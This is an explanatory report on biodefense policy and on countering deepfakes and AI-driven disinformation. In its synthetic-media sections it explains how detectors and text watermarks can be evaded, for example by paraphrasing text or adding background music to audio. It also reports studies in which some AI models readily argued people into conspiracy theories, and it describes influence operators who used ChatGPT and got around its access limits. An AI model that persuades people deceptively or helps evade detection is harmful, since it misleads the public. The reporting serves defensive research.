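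Attempts to improve BioWatch have gone badly. DHS wanted automated sensors that would give a result in under six hours, at an estimated cost of $3.1 billion over the first five years, but canceled the project in 2014 after prototypes performed poorly. It dropped another upgrade in 2018 as neither feasible nor affordable. GAO's *Biodefense* describes the next replacement, which would detect unusual changes in the air. DHS had already postponed decisions on it by late 2021.

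DHS's basic mistake was to install the sensors nationwide before showing that they worked. It could have started more cheaply in a few cities, with a stated detection target and rehearsals of what officials would do after an alarm.

### Operation Warp Speed

Chinese scientists released the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 on January 11, 2020. Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine 326 days later, and the United States authorized two in December. Earlier vaccines had usually taken years to develop.

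The first two American COVID-19 vaccines used messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs human cells to make a harmless piece of the virus so that the immune system learns to recognize it. The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 and committed roughly $18 billion to vaccines by the end of the year. Moderna received development money as well as orders. Pfizer took no development money from the program, but had a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses if its vaccine succeeded.

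BioShield had guaranteed purchases too, so they alone can't explain the difference. Warp Speed also backed six vaccines, while BioShield had depended on VaxGen alone for its new anthrax vaccine. If each of the six had a 40 percent chance of success and the chances were independent, there was a 95 percent chance that at least one would succeed (1 − 0.6^6). Warp Speed also paid for manufacturing before the trials had finished. Some of that money was bound to be wasted, but the loss was small compared with the harm from a pandemic that was killing thousands of people a day.

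The scientists also had a head start. Researchers had worked on mRNA for decades. Others had studied MERS, a related coronavirus, and learned how to hold its spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognize.

COVID-19's spread also made the vaccine trials faster. Moderna's final trial enrolled about 30,000 people, and within months 185 people in the placebo group had fallen ill with COVID-19, compared with 11 in the vaccine group. Developers of anthrax vaccines can't run a trial like that because so few people catch the disease, so they have to rely mainly on animal experiments and blood tests.

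Estimates of the lives saved by COVID-19 vaccines vary widely. In 2022 Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London put the number at 14.4 million worldwide in the first year of vaccination, or 19.8 million after including unreported deaths. In 2025 John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated that vaccines had saved about 2.5 million lives (range 1.4 million to 4 million) by October 2024. Watson's model includes people who never caught the virus because vaccination slowed its spread. Ioannidis's team counted mainly the direct protection of vaccinated people and assumed that the virus was less deadly.

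These estimates cover all COVID-19 vaccines, including some developed without American money. But even if Warp Speed saved only 100,000 lives, it would have cost about $180,000 per life, far below the $10 million or more that American agencies typically consider worth spending to prevent a death.

Warp Speed is strong evidence that a rich government can speed up a vaccine against a natural virus. It's weaker evidence that a government could do the same after an attack, because an attacker could choose a disease for which scientists have no head start. According to a paper from GCSP, a security institute in Geneva, one person with a list of pandemic viruses could also start several pandemics at once.

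### The 2025 cancellations

The mRNA technology that Warp Speed backed soon lost much of its American public funding. In May 2025 HHS stopped funding late-stage development of Moderna's mRNA bird flu vaccine, to which it had committed up to $766 million. In August it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, but let a few nearly finished contracts continue.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said that mRNA vaccines failed to protect effectively against infections such as COVID-19 and flu. These vaccines are much better at preventing severe illness than infection, but preventing severe illness is most of what a country needs from a vaccine in a pandemic. HHS put about $500 million into vaccines made from whole, inactivated viruses, an older method that is usually slower because manufacturers have to grow the virus first.

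Other funders replaced little of the money. In December 2025 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international vaccine funder, offered up to $54 million for the final trial of Moderna's bird flu vaccine, about 7 percent of the earlier American commitment. In January 2026 Moderna's chief executive said the company didn't plan new late-stage trials of vaccines for infectious diseases because of opposition in the United States.

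An article in War on the Rocks (2026) makes a military case for reversing course. It notes that COVID-19 took the destroyer USS Kidd out of service in 2020, and that scientists can design an mRNA vaccine within hours of learning a pathogen's genome. The argument may persuade people who care little about public health agencies. But a rapid vaccine platform also needs trained staff, working factories and companies that expect to be paid, and a government that has canceled contracts once will find it harder to convince companies that it will honor new ones. Philanthropists can keep a promising trial running, but they can't replace a government as the buyer of hundreds of millions of doses.

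### Defenses against unknown pathogens

A vaccine arrives late even if everything goes well. CEPI wants to cut the time between sequencing a virus's genome and having a vaccine to 100 days. If cases doubled about every three days, as they did in many cities in early 2020, one case would become more than eight billion within 100 days. In reality people would stay home and the virus would run out of people to infect, but by then a deadly virus would have done terrible damage. If cases doubled every ten days instead, there would be about 1,000 after 100 days (2^10). Even a modest defense can therefore make a vaccine far more useful if it works from the first day.

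In *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) calculated what the United States would need to survive until a vaccine was ready. For a fast-spreading lethal disease, they recommend stockpiling enough reusable respirators for workers in vital jobs, such as those who run power plants and food supplies. They also recommend equipment to clean the air in those workplaces. For a disease that spreads widely before anyone has symptoms, they add sequencing of sewage and nasal swabs. They assumed a nearly ideal response by officials and the public, so these defenses may be less effective in practice.

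The respirators are fairly cheap. *The Four Pillars* puts the price of a reusable half-face respirator at $20 to $80 and estimates that it gives roughly ten times the protection of a disposable N95 mask. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* reports that storing them takes about 1.5 percent of the warehouse space needed for the equivalent N95s. The facepieces often last ten years in storage and the filters five. At $50 each, respirators for 50 million workers would cost $2.5 billion, less than half of BioShield's original budget. A later government could neglect the stockpile, as happened with Jynneos, but the respirators would remain usable for years. Besides the respirators, workers need training and a good fit.

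Patel and colleagues recommend cleaning the air in vital workplaces at a rate equivalent to replacing all of it 2.5 times an hour. In a room that already gets one air change an hour, this raises the total to 3.5 and cuts the virus in well-mixed air by about 71 percent (1 − 1/3.5). Filters or ultraviolet light can do this. Conventional germicidal lamps can hurt eyes and skin, so installers put them inside ducts or high on the walls and shield them from people. Far-ultraviolet light has a shorter wavelength, about 200 to 230 nanometers, and barely penetrates the skin, so SecureBio's *Physical Defenses* favors far-ultraviolet lamps that shine directly into occupied rooms. Rethink Priorities' *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* describes the evidence on safety as strong, but the lamps as too expensive for mass use at the prices it found. The lamps also produce some ozone, so a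 room still needs ventilation.

There is good evidence from real buildings that ultraviolet light kills airborne germs, and mixed evidence that it prevents human infections:

- During a measles epidemic in 1941, ultraviolet lamps protected children in schools near Philadelphia. About 13 percent of susceptible children caught measles in classrooms with the lamps, compared with 54 percent in those without. Later school studies elsewhere found little benefit, perhaps because children also infected each other on buses and at home.
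- In a hospital in Lima, researchers piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. About 35 percent of the animals became infected when the lamps were off, and about 10 percent when they were on.
- A randomized trial in four Australian care homes, published in 2025, found 9 percent fewer respiratory infections with lamps in the shared areas, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A secondary analysis found a reduction of about 12 percent.
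- Far-ultraviolet lamps removed more than 99 percent of an airborne mouse virus from an occupied room at Columbia University. That study measured virus in the air, not illness.

Cleaning the air in one building doesn't protect people from infections they catch elsewhere, so trials in single buildings may understate what cleaner air across a whole city would do. A funder could test this by cleaning the air in most of the schools, offices and care homes in several randomly chosen towns and comparing flu rates there with those in similar towns. Such a trial would be expensive, but it could be run before any attack because it would measure ordinary seasonal flu.

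Early detection can also work without knowing in advance which virus to look for. Ordinary sewage tests look for particular viruses. In 2022 one such program found poliovirus in London before it had paralyzed anyone there, and officials offered an extra vaccine dose to every child in the city aged one to nine. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, and software looks for anything new or growing fast. Patel and colleagues recommend reading 145 billion fragments a day from the sites where ten major airports empty aircraft toilets. So many are needed because a new virus would be a tiny part of the sewage. If it accounted for one fragment in a billion, the system would detect about 145 of its fragments a day. They also recommend reading 16 million longer fragments a day from the nasal swabs of 10,000 volunteers.

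BioWatch's record is a reason to test such a network before expanding it. The operators would have to decide how many strange fragments justify an alarm, and who would do what next.

Dual-use spillover from these defenses is probably low. An attacker can't learn how to make a virus by studying an air filter, and engineers can test filters and lamps with harmless microbes rather than dangerous ones. Sequencing carries somewhat more risk, since publishing the genome of a newly found pathogen could help someone recreate it. A government could also become more willing to use a contagious weapon if only its own people had protective equipment, as with Countryland's wall. Selling respirators widely or sharing their designs would reduce that danger.

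Attackers could still respond by choosing a disease that spreads through food, water or insects. That shift would help rich countries, where sanitation already limits most such diseases. Patel and colleagues worry more about a pathogen that grows and persists in the environment. They consider protecting people from it with sealed suits and shelters with filtered air, which still need basic research.

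### What AI adds

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*. Anthropic doesn't offer these abilities for general use in its most capable model, because they could also help someone develop a biological weapon.

The same article describes a RAND strategy from that month that proposes nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. They include controlling access to dangerous information, keeping materials from attackers and looking for signs of misuse. Steph Guerra, the lead author, told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". She worries more about open biological tools and data than about proprietary ones, and wants only legitimate scientists to have access to the most easily misused data.

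The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) also warns that company safeguards are not enough, because they don't cover open models. The commission wants the United States to invest in AI for disease surveillance, countermeasures and tracing attacks to their source. It adds that AI companies need information about biological threats from the government, and the government needs access to the companies' best models.

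OpenAI has started to provide such access through Rosalind Biodefense, which it launched on May 29, 2026, according to Buntz's *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (2026). The program pays for approved developers of defenses to use GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names several early users. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying how AI could help it choose and test countermeasures, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model to screen enzymes, and CEPI has access to support its 100-day vaccine goal.

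This partly addresses Moulange's complaint that the people who design countermeasures have some of the worst access to AI. CEPI is a good choice because it already funds vaccine developers who could use the results. But OpenAI announced partnerships and plans without reporting any measured improvements. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) promises exercises and pilot projects to measure whether AI makes defenders better prepared. It also concedes that "Biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, factories, clinics and public trust.

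Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows how much time those physical steps take. The last row covers all the vaccines used in the United States.

| Step | Time taken | What AI might save |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine from the genome | 2 days | Almost no time, but a better design may be less likely to fail |
| Making and checking the first batch | 63 days | Some time in planning and quality checks |
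| Early trials | 133 days | Some time in choosing doses and analyzing results, but people's immune systems need weeks to respond |
| Final trial and authorization | 144 days | Some time in recruitment and paperwork, but researchers still have to wait for enough infections |
| Delivery, until half of Americans had completed their first course | 231 days | Some time in scheduling, but little in building factories or persuading people |

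Even if AI had made the first two steps instantaneous, authorization would still have taken 277 days. AI could save more time for diseases that scientists understand poorly, where finding a working design may take years, as it has with HIV. It might also have helped VaxGen, whose vaccine was unstable, find a more stable protein before the company promised millions of doses.

Attackers also have to do slow physical work, such as obtaining DNA, growing the pathogen and finding a way to spread it. But they don't need regulators' approval, a 30,000-person trial or a dose for every citizen, so if AI makes design equally fast for both sides, defenders have more slow steps left. In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) also expect AI to help both sides, by improving detection and crisis response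 while enabling more sophisticated weapons.

Governments can shorten the steps in vaccine development that AI can't. They can test vaccines against one member of each dangerous virus family in advance, so that a vaccine against a new virus in the same family needs fewer early trials. They can agree on trial plans with regulators and hospitals before an outbreak, and pay factories to keep production lines ready by making other vaccines. If early trials took one month instead of more than four, authorization would come about 100 days sooner, far more time than AI could save by designing the vaccine faster.

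## Countering synthetic media and false claims

People disagree much more about who the attacker is when the weapon is a false claim than when it is a deadly virus. A law against false claims can therefore look like a defense to the government that passes it and like censorship to others. In 2019 Singapore gave its ministers the power to order corrections of false statements online, and the first people to receive such orders included opposition politicians and government critics. In March 2022 Russia made spreading "false information" about its army a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison.

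Even in democracies, efforts to counter false claims can suppress claims that are still in dispute. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that claimed COVID-19 was man-made, and stopped three months later as more scientists called for an investigation of a possible laboratory origin. A state can also defend its own citizens against false claims while spreading them abroad. A Reuters investigation in 2024 found that the US military had used fake accounts to turn Filipinos against China's COVID-19 vaccine.

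Some uses of synthetic media have an obvious attacker. In early 2024, criminals on a video call impersonated the colleagues of an employee at the engineering company Arup, and the employee sent them about $25 million. A company can prevent most fraud of this kind by requiring staff to call a known number before they transfer money, so it doesn't have to detect the fake or judge anyone's opinions.

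### How detectors work

A deepfake is a picture, video or audio recording that AI has made or altered to look or sound real. To train a detector, developers collect thousands of real and fake files, label each one, and adjust a program until it gives the fakes higher scores. The program may learn to detect strange textures where a face meets the hair, or frequencies missing from a cloned voice. It may also learn patterns specific to the training files. If most of the fakes came from two generators, the program may detect fakes from those generators but miss most others.

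A detector can also help train a generator. In a generative adversarial network, a method from 2014, one program makes images while a second tries to tell them from real ones. The first program adjusts itself after each round so that more of its images pass. Someone with a copy of a finished detector can use it in a similar way, by calculating which tiny changes to the pixels make it less likely to flag a fake. Without a copy, they can submit variations of the fake until one passes. This risk is a good reason to limit who can use a detector and how often.

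Even describing a detector can help forgers. In 2018 Siwei Lyu, a researcher in a program run by DARPA, noticed that people in deepfakes hardly ever blinked, because the photos used to train the generators mostly showed open eyes. Within weeks of posting the finding online, his team received deepfakes in which people blinked.

DARPA ran two programs to detect manipulated media. Media Forensics, which began in 2016, developed tools to find inconsistent pixels, violations of physics such as impossible shadows, and conflicts with other information about an event. The tools from its successor, Semantic Forensics, were designed to find mistakes in meaning, such as mismatched earrings, and were also meant to identify which system had made a fake and whether someone intended harm. The programs produced prototypes, a public catalog of tools, and models of how particular leaders talk and move, which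 can expose imitations. They did not produce a general detector that keeps working as generators change, and there is no public estimate of how much deception their tools have prevented.

### Accuracy outside the laboratory

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on material whose authenticity people had questioned. The dataset contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, collected from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a free nonprofit detection service. The files came from 88 websites and covered 52 languages.

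Their main measure, AUC, is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Measure | Video | Audio | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of open-source detectors on their original tests | 0.87–0.96 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.94–0.99 |
| AUC of the same detectors on real-world material | 0.50–0.63 | 0.43–0.58 | 0.52–0.56 |
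| Best accuracy after retraining on part of the new material | 75% | 86% | 69% |
| Best accuracy of a commercial detector | 78% | 89% | 82% |

Detectors that had been nearly perfect in the laboratory did little better than guessing. Retraining greatly improved the detection of fake video and audio, which suggests that old training data was a large part of the problem. The audio results may be too favorable, because Chandra and colleagues used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings. They estimate that trained human analysts are right at least 90 percent of the time.

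A simple open-source detector can perform about as well as a commercial one. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025), Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung retuned such a detector and reached 81 percent on the same images. But in a newer test, described in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), leading detectors fall toward chance on a set of images chosen because they had fooled people. In another, simple changes to image quality defeat most open-source detectors. Research reviewed in *VendorBench-100* (2026) also shows that detectors do worse on output from unfamiliar generators and on files that have been compressed or resized, as constantly happens on social media.

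Evading a detector may take no skill. Forgers often add background music for other reasons, and in Chandra and colleagues' tests, it lowered the accuracy of retrained audio detectors by 18 percent and made them miss many more fakes. Chandra and colleagues share their collection only with verified researchers, so that forgers can't easily practice on it.

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. In a test where about six in ten images were fake, the best commercial image detector caught 71 percent of the fakes, and 99 percent of the images it flagged were fake. The published scores imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 1 percent of the real images. If a platform received a million images and 1 percent were fake, the detector would flag 7,100 fakes and about 9,900 real images, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. (It might do better on ordinary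 photos, since the real images in the test were ones that someone had already found suspicious.) Detectors are therefore more useful to a journalist checking one suspicious video than to a platform that wants to delete fakes automatically.

### Watermarks and provenance data

Labeling avoids the need to guess a file's origin, because the program that makes the file also marks it. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content. Provenance data is attached to a file and records where it came from and how it was changed. A camera or editing program can sign this record cryptographically so that anyone can detect later tampering.

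| Mark | What it usually survives | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Reposting and screenshots | Cropping or painting over it |
| Provenance data | Copying the original file | Screenshots, and platforms that strip attached data from uploads |
| Hidden image watermark | Moderate compression and resizing | Heavy editing, or having another AI model redraw the image |
| Text watermark | Copying and light editing | Paraphrasing or translation |

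One common text watermark uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model slightly favors one half. People who don't know the key pick from the favored half about 50 percent of the time. If 65 percent of the words in a 200-word text come from the favored halves, the probability of that happening by chance is less than one in 10,000. For a 20-word text with the same percentage, it is about one in eight, which is too high to show that the text was watermarked.

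A campaign that posts one-line comments may also leave no detectable watermark. Watermarking slightly influences a model's choice of words, and a co-chair of the group that drafted the EU's labeling code says this harms quality only in very short texts. The drafters set the threshold for watermarking at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). Anthropic has announced that future Claude models will watermark their text. The mark can show that Claude was probably involved, but it can't be traced to a person or a conversation.

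Labeling AI images also doesn't expose the fakes that go unlabeled. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 images online come from AI, and a law gets 90 of those labeled. Only 10 of the remaining 910 images are synthetic, so somebody who trusts unlabeled images will be right about 99 percent of the time. But those 10 will include most of the images made to deceive. Labels could make these fakes more convincing if people learn to trust unlabeled images. A forger might also add an AI watermark to a genuine photo to discredit it.

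Provenance data is more useful for proving that something is real than for identifying fakes. A news agency can publish a photo with a signed record from the camera, which makes it harder for a politician to dismiss the photo as a deepfake. Readers still have to trust the agency, because a photo of a staged event can carry the same kind of record.

### The EU's labeling rules

The EU AI Act's transparency duties took effect on August 2, 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that AI companies must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect, and that people who publish deepfakes must disclose them. Chatbots must make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply with the marking rule. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

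The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes a voluntary code that companies can follow to meet these duties. According to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, publishers must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, but media companies are exempt if they review the text and take editorial responsibility for it. The law firm Cobalt notes that nobody has to mark content that was already circulating on August 2, though the Commission recommends doing so where possible.

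These rules will probably lead to many more labels on ordinary AI content, because large companies have a lot to lose. They will do much less about a foreign intelligence service running an open-weight model on its own computers. The EU has gone further than labeling where almost everyone agrees about the harm. Since December 2 it has banned AI "nudification" apps and systems that can generate child sexual abuse material, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover.

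### Prebunking on YouTube

Prebunking means teaching people to recognize a manipulation technique before they encounter it. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues at Cambridge, Bristol and Google's Jigsaw unit published the best-known test in 2022. They made five short cartoons about techniques such as scapegoating and emotionally manipulative language. The examples came from popular culture, including *Star Wars*, so viewers didn't have to take a political side.

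After six online experiments, the researchers showed two of the videos as advertisements to about a million American YouTube users. Within roughly a day, YouTube asked some viewers, and a control group who had not seen the videos, to identify the technique in a sample headline. Across 22,632 answers, viewers were right about 5 percentage points more often than the control group.

The effect is small, but an advertisement cost only about five cents per view, so a funder pays about $1 for each additional person who can recognize the technique a day later ($0.05 / 0.05). It is much less certain that this spending reduces harm, because the field test didn't measure what viewers later believed or shared. Prebunking can also make people suspicious of true information. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalyzed studies of prebunking games in 2023 and found that players had mostly become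 more willing to call any headline false, including true ones.

Prebunking still has two advantages for a government. It teaches people to recognize manipulation techniques without ruling on particular claims, so it is harder to turn into censorship. It also gives propagandists little help, since they already know the techniques.

### Community Notes

The social network X lets users write corrections, called Community Notes, and attaches a note to a post only if enough people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. This is one way to settle who decides what is false, but it is slow because each note must wait for ratings from different sides.

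*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts for which somebody proposed a note between March and June 2023. X attached notes to 6,757 of them, or 17 percent. For each of these, the study built a comparison from posts without notes that had been spreading in the same way until the note appeared.

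Attaching a note to a post cut its later reposts by 46.1 percent and later views by 13.5 percent. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were only 11.6 percent for reposts and 5.5 percent for views. The two repost figures imply that about three-quarters of the reposts came before the note (1 − 11.6/46.1).

| Time before the note appeared | Fall in later reposts | Fall in all reposts |
|---|---|---|
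| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Posts that receive fast notes may differ in other ways, so speed may not explain all of the difference in the table. But delay is still a serious weakness, because a post gets half of its views within about 80 minutes, according to research cited in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023).

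The delay may also explain why studies seem to conflict. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that one team estimated a 61 percent reduction in the spread of posts with notes, while another analysis by the same team found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Both could be right, because a late note can halve a post's later spread and barely change the total. Repost counts may also miss other benefits of notes. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), which covers 237,677 posts, suggests that authors are more likely to delete a post after a note appears.

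X has since shortened the delay, and it now automatically attaches existing notes to new posts that reuse the same image or link. AI could shorten the delay further by drafting notes, with people still deciding which ones appear. Speeding up notes this way would be a better use of money than writing more notes that appear after two days.

### AI that argues for and against conspiracies

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with AI could weaken belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had considered very hard to change. In experiments with 2,190 American believers, GPT-4 Turbo responded over three rounds of conversation to the evidence each person gave for their belief. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and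 found one misleading and none false.

An AI that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory might equally talk them into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked with an AI model that the researchers had instructed, at random, to argue for or against the theory.

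The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In the third, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. The fourth used newer models with their normal safeguards and gave them permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Rise in belief when AI argued for the theory | Fall in belief when AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
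| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

The first two experiments found no significant difference between arguing for a conspiracy and arguing against one. People rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it promoted the conspiracy. Arguing against conspiracies had some advantages, though. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against a conspiracy, compared with 7 percent when it argued for one.

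People were also more cautious in public than in private. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post and said whether they would share it. The share willing to publish a post supporting a theory fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it. When the AI argued for a theory, that share rose by less than nine points with every model, and no increase was statistically significant. If people behave the same way on real platforms, false beliefs may spread less easily than the changes in private belief suggest.

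Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and hardly reduced its ability to debunk them. With that instruction, the model refused to argue for the conspiracy theory in 15 percent of conversations and made weaker arguments in the rest. It still persuaded some people by choosing true facts that gave a false impression. A fact-checker who examines one claim at a time would miss this.

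OpenAI's GPT-5.2 shows that a company can build this kind of restraint into a model. When researchers told it to promote a conspiracy theory, it usually argued against the theory, and belief in it fell by 14 points. But Claude, Gemini and Grok mostly complied, so a propagandist could use one of them instead. An open-weight model would be even harder to control. Safeguards in one company's model therefore protect that company's users more than they stop a determined attacker.

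Corrections also worked well. In the first experiment, people who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then talked to an AI that rebutted the false claims, and they ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. This is encouraging, but the researchers corrected people immediately and admitted the deception, while victims of a secret campaign rarely get a prompt correction or an admission.

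### Persuasion and accuracy

Conspiracy theories are mostly false, which may give debunkers an advantage they wouldn't have in an ordinary political argument. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults and 19 AI models. The models tried to move each person toward a chosen position, and the researchers compared the results with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

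The typical conversation lasted nine minutes and moved opinion by about nine percentage points. Between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Adapting the argument to the individual, a widely feared tactic, added less than one percentage point.

Telling a model to use facts and evidence helped most, making it 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. But the most persuasive settings also produced more errors. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI with the most persuasive combination of settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

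The errors don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An honest campaign may therefore lose little persuasive power by checking its facts, at least on issues where each side has true arguments.

Limiting access to the biggest models won't stop attackers from getting persuasive AI. Researchers trained a program to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose among a small open-weight model's answers. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, matching an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Better models also help anyone who uses them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI now beats even expert human persuaders in written conversations.

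### The reach of real campaigns

Researchers pay people to take part in these experiments, but a propagandist has to find people willing to talk to a chatbot. Suppose a campaign's posts reach a million people and one in a thousand spends nine minutes with its chatbot. If those 1,000 people each move ten points toward the campaign's position, the average opinion of the million moves by 0.01 points.

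The two campaigns described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, relied mostly on older methods. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Iranian operators used seven fake journalist identities to place articles about the US-Iran conflict. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, but these got few likes, views or replies.

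The Russian operators ran a front organization in Latin America, the Social Research Center, whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 for impact, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior.

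Both campaigns achieved more by borrowing the credibility of real editors and researchers than by posting large numbers of comments. A watermark wouldn't have exposed the center's research, because its employees had written much of it themselves. Editors might have stopped many of the Iranian articles by checking, without any AI, whether the contributors existed.

OpenAI could see what the operators typed, which is evidence that outside detectors don't have. Banning the accounts probably disrupted both campaigns, but the bans came late, after the Iranian articles had been appearing for 15 months. The disruption also may not last, because the operators had already used VPNs to get around OpenAI's restrictions on where people can use ChatGPT, and they could switch to another company's model.

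AI companies already have the largest audience for AI persuasion. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. A popular model trained to answer accurately could therefore reach far more people than any debunking campaign. This reach also gives a few companies great influence over political belief, so outsiders need to be able to test how the models answer disputed questions.

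### Money and the argument about censorship

The United States has cut much of its public funding for this work. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, closed in December 2024 after Congress did not renew it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its successor in April 2025, saying the office had cost more than $50 million a year and had worked to silence Americans. That month, the National Science Foundation canceled grants for research on misinformation, arguing that such work could be used to restrict free speech.

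The critics had a real example in the Global Engagement Center's $100,000 grant to the Global Disinformation Index, a British organization that also rated American news sites and discouraged advertisers from using those it considered risky. Conservative publications were among the worst-rated sites. The center said the grant was for work abroad, but a government that funds an organization to judge foreign media can end up supporting one that also judges the government's domestic critics.

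The center also did work that is easier to defend. In 2024, for instance, it exposed a Russian-backed organization that was spreading false claims about American health programs in Africa. Little public evidence shows how many people either kind of work influenced, so nobody can say how much protection the cuts removed.

Future funders could avoid part of this dispute by paying separately for defenses against fraud and impersonation, where the attacker is obvious. Philanthropy can help but is not a dependable replacement. TrueMedia.org, whose users supplied much of the material for Deepfake-Eval-2024, closed in January 2025, less than a year after launching.

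Independent researchers also need data. Slaughter and colleagues could measure Community Notes because X publishes its notes and ratings, and because they could check repost and view counts every five minutes. In 2023 X began charging high prices for large-scale access to its data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the company €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Enforcing access costs a government little and doesn't require it to decide which claims are true.
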